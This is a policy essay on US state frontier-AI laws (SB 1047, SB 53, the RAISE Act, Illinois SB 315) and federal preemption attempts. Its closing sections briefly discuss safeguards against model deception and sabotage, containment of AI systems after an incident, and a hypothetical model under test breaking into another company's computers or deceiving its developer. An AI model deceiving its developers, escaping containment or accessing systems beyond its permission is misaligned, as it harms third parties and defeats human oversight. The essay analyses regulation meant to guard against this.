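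Wiener also said that he would have welcomed these criticisms from Newsom's office "when there was time to make changes to the bill". If so, the bill's supporters had spent months bargaining with committees and companies without learning what Newsom would accept. He had little reason to tell them, because the Assembly lacked the votes to override a veto. The opponents contacted Newsom before the full Assembly had voted. The House Democrats wrote to him on 15 August and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on 22 August. The more than 4,000 calls that the sponsors reported from supporters came in September.

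### Political capital and SB 53

Six weeks before the veto, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Calvin whether the campaign was using up political capital on a bill that might soon look mistaken. He said he was uncertain but thought political capital was "more like a muscle that you build". SB 1047 had shown which groups would support such a law, and they would still be there next time. He gave the example of another Wiener bill, about car break-ins in San Francisco. To convict a thief, prosecutors had to prove that the car door had been locked, which is hard after somebody has smashed the window. Wiener had to introduce the bill at least three times before it passed in 2024.

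The example shows that sensible bills can fail repeatedly and then pass. It is weaker evidence about the value of building political strength, because Calvin described no industry organising against the change. He admitted that the opponents of SB 1047 had been building strength too.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier AI. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had written the letter Pelosi cited against the bill. Wiener described two of the leaders as opponents of SB 1047 and one as more sympathetic. While the group worked, he introduced SB 53, which contained only the least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In the spring of 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about safety, and Wiener added its recommendations to the bill. This time the governor's terms were in writing before the legislature voted,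 and a veto would have meant rejecting his own experts' advice. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, and take reasonable care | Publish one; the state does not set its content |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Damages and penalties | No new liability |
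| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, even if the danger breaks no law | Protected, even if the danger breaks no law |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Wiener summed up the difference by calling SB 1047 a liability law, which "didn't fly", and SB 53 a transparency law. He said a company with no safety policy could comply with SB 53 by admitting it had none, but embarrassment would stop most companies from doing so. However, Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, described publishing a safety framework as a requirement for certain developers. Goldman's account is probably safer to rely on, because Wiener was speaking from memory and was vague about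 other details.

SB 53 looks a lot like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal without the liability, which Anthropic had called the core of that proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway in 2025, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047. That was harsher than Amodei's own assessment of SB 1047 when it was on its way to the governor. Ball's position had changed less, since days after the veto he had suggested that legislators salvage SB 1047's transparency rules, whistleblower protections and perhaps its audits.

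Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the SB 1047 campaign had made SB 53 possible by bringing together the unions and actors, getting legislators used to the idea and leading Newsom to appoint the working group. She also said that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory", because the release of reasoning models that succeeded o1 had made Sacramento more anxious about AI. She was proudest of a provision on models that a company uses internally but has not released. Industry wanted it removed, and she credits its survival to advocates who knew the subject and were in the room.

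Calvin's prediction held up fairly well, but the coalition was also backing a less demanding bill the second time. It could not save the audits, and Wiener had given up liability. Revanur now thinks that the word "liability" was itself politically toxic, and that SB 1047 may have done some harm by proposing too much too soon. She prefers to find something that a few labs already do voluntarily and write it into law. Calvin had described SB 1047 in almost the same words, so her lesson is mostly about what happens when a legislator adds liability to the labs' promises. Wiener drew a lesson about publicity. He said people on both sides had projected their hopes and fears onto SB 1047 and argued about a much bigger bill than the one he had written.

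### What the campaigns cost the advocates

In early 2025 Encode filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outsider to a case) supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. That August, while negotiations over SB 53 continued, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his house as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

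Calvin didn't tell the full story until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. On 10 October he accused OpenAI of using Musk's case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said the subpoena demanded all his private communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it.

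Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about money, but not for the demand for Calvin's messages about a state bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs another group that received a subpoena, said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but the company had asked for what amounted to a list of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the broad requests do not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. But Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin told Goldman in October that OpenAI had not replied, which suggests that the company could manage without them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

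Encode had three full-time employees at the time, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Revanur said they worried that their conversations with legislators would leak during the negotiations. She still put out a conciliatory statement granting that OpenAI's concerns about collusion were reasonable. When 80,000 Hours suggested this looked like appeasement, she said Encode would keep meeting OpenAI's lobbyists in state after state and needed to be able to work with them. OpenAI later supported the Illinois audit law, which she believes vindicates her approach, though she gives much of the credit to pressure from the company's employees.

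The opponents' strength showed most clearly in election spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections), raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms. Its targets included Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic backed a rival fund. According to Revanur, some people behind Leading the Future had worked on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund whose preferred candidates won about 90 per cent of their races in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors.

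Revanur called some of these funds "a paper tiger". She argued that Fairshake succeeded because few voters care about cryptocurrency, whereas the public is increasingly worried about AI. She also said some candidates had gained donations and name recognition from being attacked. But in the same interview she said she did not expect AI to decide many votes in 2026. If she is right, Leading the Future was in much the same position as Fairshake, because its issue would decide few votes either. It also does not have to beat every candidate it attacks, since state legislators who watch one expensive campaign may decide to leave AI safety bills to somebody else.

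## Choosing a state legislature: how far one state's law reaches

In August 2024, Calvin told 80,000 Hours that people interested in AI policy underrated state legislatures, not only California's. He argued that a law in one large state can change what companies sell everywhere. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, so parts of his argument can now be checked.

### The argument from market size

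Calvin started from a state's ordinary powers to decide what companies may sell within its borders and who pays when a product does harm. Companies prefer to offer the same product in every state, so a company that has to change its product for a large state will probably change it for the whole country. He concluded that California's leverage came more from its customers than from its laboratories, and that New York, Texas and Florida had leverage too.

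He used the same reasoning against the claim that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. Moving away wouldn't exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. A company would give up the California market only if complying cost more than the market was worth.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year in the United States, spread evenly over the population. About $120 million of that comes from California and about $3.3 million from Montana. Calvin estimated that complying with SB 1047 for a model that cost $150 million to train would cost at most $13.5 million. The company would pay that to stay in California but might well leave Montana. Calvin acknowledged that a small state that pushes too far may lose the product. But if the company already complies in California, an identical law in Montana costs it almost nothing extra, so a small state can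 copy a large state's law with little risk of driving the company away.

Companies have withheld products from Europe, a bigger market than California, which makes it a harder case for Calvin. He said those decisions had more to do with antitrust and privacy rules, and that SB 1047 also covered companies headquartered in California, so Meta would have had to move its offices as well as stop selling in the state to avoid the bill. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the company's location, which he had said mattered less.

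Whistleblower protection is labour law, so California's protects only people who work in California. If a state sues a company before any harm has occurred, the state's case may also depend on where the company is. Calvin thought these limits reduced a state's leverage by a few per cent rather than orders of magnitude.

Calvin said a federal law "would be much better" and that he would be glad to see Congress replace SB 1047 with a uniform national standard, but he didn't expect one soon. Congress had been promising a data privacy law for years without passing one, while California had gone ahead on privacy and green energy.

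Calvin therefore told people considering a career in AI policy that state work was worthwhile, even where there was no AI industry. Having worked in the U.S. Senate and then on a state bill, he had found "a lot more opportunity to move policy" in the states. An opponent's figures support his claim about opportunity. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) counted 238 state laws on technology in 2024 and one federal law. Calvin's advice about small states remains untested, because the three states that have passed frontier laws are all among the six most populous.

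### The pork case

Calvin's legal precedent was *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12 against a challenge from pork producers. The ballot measure bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces, even if the farm is in another state.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that this limits what states can do even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders. It also may not burden interstate commerce in a way "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. In the pork case, the majority found the burden too small to matter. Farmers could change how they raised all their pigs, keep a separate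 herd for California, or stop selling there, and they could pass some of the cost on to customers.

Calvin acknowledged that the decision was close. Three justices wanted to abandon the *Pike* test, but the other six wanted to keep it. Four of those six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, would have sent the case back to a lower court because they thought the producers had a plausible claim. Perault and Ramaswamy write incorrectly that the four would have struck Proposition 12 down. The Court left open how heavy a burden has to be before it is excessive. The limits on regulating conduct in other states are also unsettled. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin because it controlled the prices of sales outside the state.

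Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI laws are more vulnerable than Proposition 12 because a start-up can't easily build a separate model for New York the way a farmer can keep a separate herd. A developer of an open-weight model might ban its use there and still be liable if somebody ignored the ban. They think states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the regulation of model development to Congress.

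This argument uses Calvin's own premise against him. The harder it is for a company to make a separate product for one state, the further that state's law reaches, and the easier it is to call the burden excessive. But Perault and Ramaswamy were mostly worried about small companies, and the heaviest duties in the laws that eventually passed apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A court would have to weigh the burden of publishing a safety plan, which most of these companies already do, against the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Their argument would be stronger against SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, because California would in effect have decided whether the rest of the country got those models.

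### A patchwork of state laws

A more common objection is that the states will write fifty incompatible laws. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied in June 2025, just after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025), he pointed out that no state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first could not conflict with any other. He argued that later states would find it easier to copy a good law than to invent their own, and that if they passed bad ones, Congress could still override them.

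Salib was also answering Dean Ball, Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, who wanted a federal standard. He argued that they should reject a decent state bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to think Congress would pass it. The Trump administration was openly hostile to AI safety regulation, and the ban on state AI laws that Congress was then considering would have lasted ten years. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation, which makes his argument more persuasive. The argument is weaker against someone who thinks a mediocre law is worse than none.

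States did copy each other, but in New York this made the law weaker. The bill that Salib defended required appropriate safeguards against disasters as well as a published plan, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed changes that City & State (2025) called a complete rewrite, and legislators won back some of their text. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and signed further amendments in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. A statement at the signing called the result a "unified benchmark" with California, Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

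MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that the final act dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The maximum penalties fell by 90%. The act still goes further than SB 53 in some respects. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, its supporters listed faster incident reporting, higher fines for repeat violations, and a dedicated, developer-funded office that can write rules.

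Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that only five senators voted against the bill and that the House passed it unanimously. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law uses the same template as the other two and adds a yearly audit.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
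|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also use the same revenue threshold, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the three states have created "essentially a national framework". Illinois legislators barred the state's cities from regulating frontier models, so they seem to have worried about a patchwork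 of rules too.

The audit is the best test of Calvin's argument, since only Illinois requires it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the act's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety plan. Within 30 days, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. If developers comply in 2028, people in every other state will be able to read the report too, so one state's law will have produced something close to a national audit.

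### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has adopted much the same theory as Calvin. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, published while the Illinois bill was pending, describes a plan he calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade a few big states to pass matching laws, which would then serve as a national standard. Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, where the technology industry had helped pass nearly identical laws in many states.

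Privacy advocates regarded most of those laws as gifts to the industry, especially because they did not let people sue over violations. The frontier laws can be read the same way. They add little liability, and a $3 million fine is trivial for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken California's bills and then pressed Hochul to align New York's law with California's. Lehane said OpenAI had been particularly successful working through the two governors, though a spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had shaped his decisions.

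Lehane described the laws as relatively strong rules that might reassure a worried public. The best evidence for his view is that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 with its audit requirement. This pleasantly surprised Calvin, who had expected the company to ask Illinois to copy New York and California and leave audits out. He said OpenAI's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", but the endorsement looked more like a deliberate reset. However, an auditor who mainly checks whether a company follows its own plan poses little threat to a company that expects to follow it.

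States can also make the law more lenient. A rival proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would only have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. This protection wouldn't reach other states the way an audit requirement does, because a victim could still sue under another state's law. Any large state can raise the standard for everyone, but a company that wants a uniform and undemanding standard has to win in every large state, which may be why OpenAI lobbies in so many of them. OpenAI will need Republican legislators to do that, and so far it has succeeded only in states run by Democrats.

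### The federal response

The first serious attempt to stop the states came in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and telling federal agencies to act against state laws. In June 2026 Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that only the Justice Department had met the order's deadlines, by setting up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department had not published its list of burdensome laws, so it could not start withholding broadband money from the states that had them.

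The task force's first success was in Colorado, whose AI law is about discrimination rather than catastrophe. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later. Legislators then moved to replace it with a narrower one. The case barely tested the Commerce Clause argument, because the state gave way almost at once. Colorado's governor had also been asking for a rewrite, whereas Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker had all presented their laws as achievements. Jung, who thinks Congress should override state AI laws, conceded that lawsuits deal with one law at a time and that the states "remain in the driver's seat".

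In March 2026 the White House turned back to Congress and asked for a statute overriding burdensome state laws, and Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was a 269-page draft for comment rather than a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed at how AI models are developed, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. That would probably have suspended much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A commission of House Democrats rejected the draft as a basis for talks, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*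 (2026).

On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. These duties are much the same as those in Illinois, where Pritzker had signed the audit requirement less than three weeks before Obernolte introduced the bill. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes a summary saying that the bill is meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

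If Congress passed such a bill, Calvin would have most of what he said he wanted from federal lawmakers in 2024. Illinois has prepared for this by letting a developer comply with SB 315 by following a federal standard instead, as long as that standard includes equivalent audits and incident reports. But in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, was still asking for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Calvin's low expectations of Congress were therefore right for at least two years.

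### Whether the laws bind anyone

As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force. Its first public test came in February, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework called for extra safeguards for such a model, including against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

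OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this. Calvin replied that, after he read the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

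Calvin and the Midas Project had both been in conflict with OpenAI, so neither was neutral. But the dispute shows a weakness in any law that makes companies keep their own promises. The company writes the promise, and if the wording is unclear, it can explain afterwards what it meant. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, so if that office doesn't sue, no court will decide whose reading was right. The compute threshold leaves another gap, because the law doesn't cover models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable they are.

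State law is weaker still when something goes wrong inside a laboratory. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containment, which would keep AI systems from getting out of the places where developers run them. Suppose a model under test breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt. In Illinois, the developer probably would not have to report it. A theft of the model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident there only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the developer must report the break-in only if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happened during a test designed to provoke it.

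SB 315 does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries might eventually bring such an incident to light, but Calvin's argument about markets doesn't cover this requirement. Proposition 12 applied to pigs whose meat was sold in California. A model that a company uses only in its San Francisco offices isn't sold in Illinois, so for that model it matters a good deal which state the laboratory is in.
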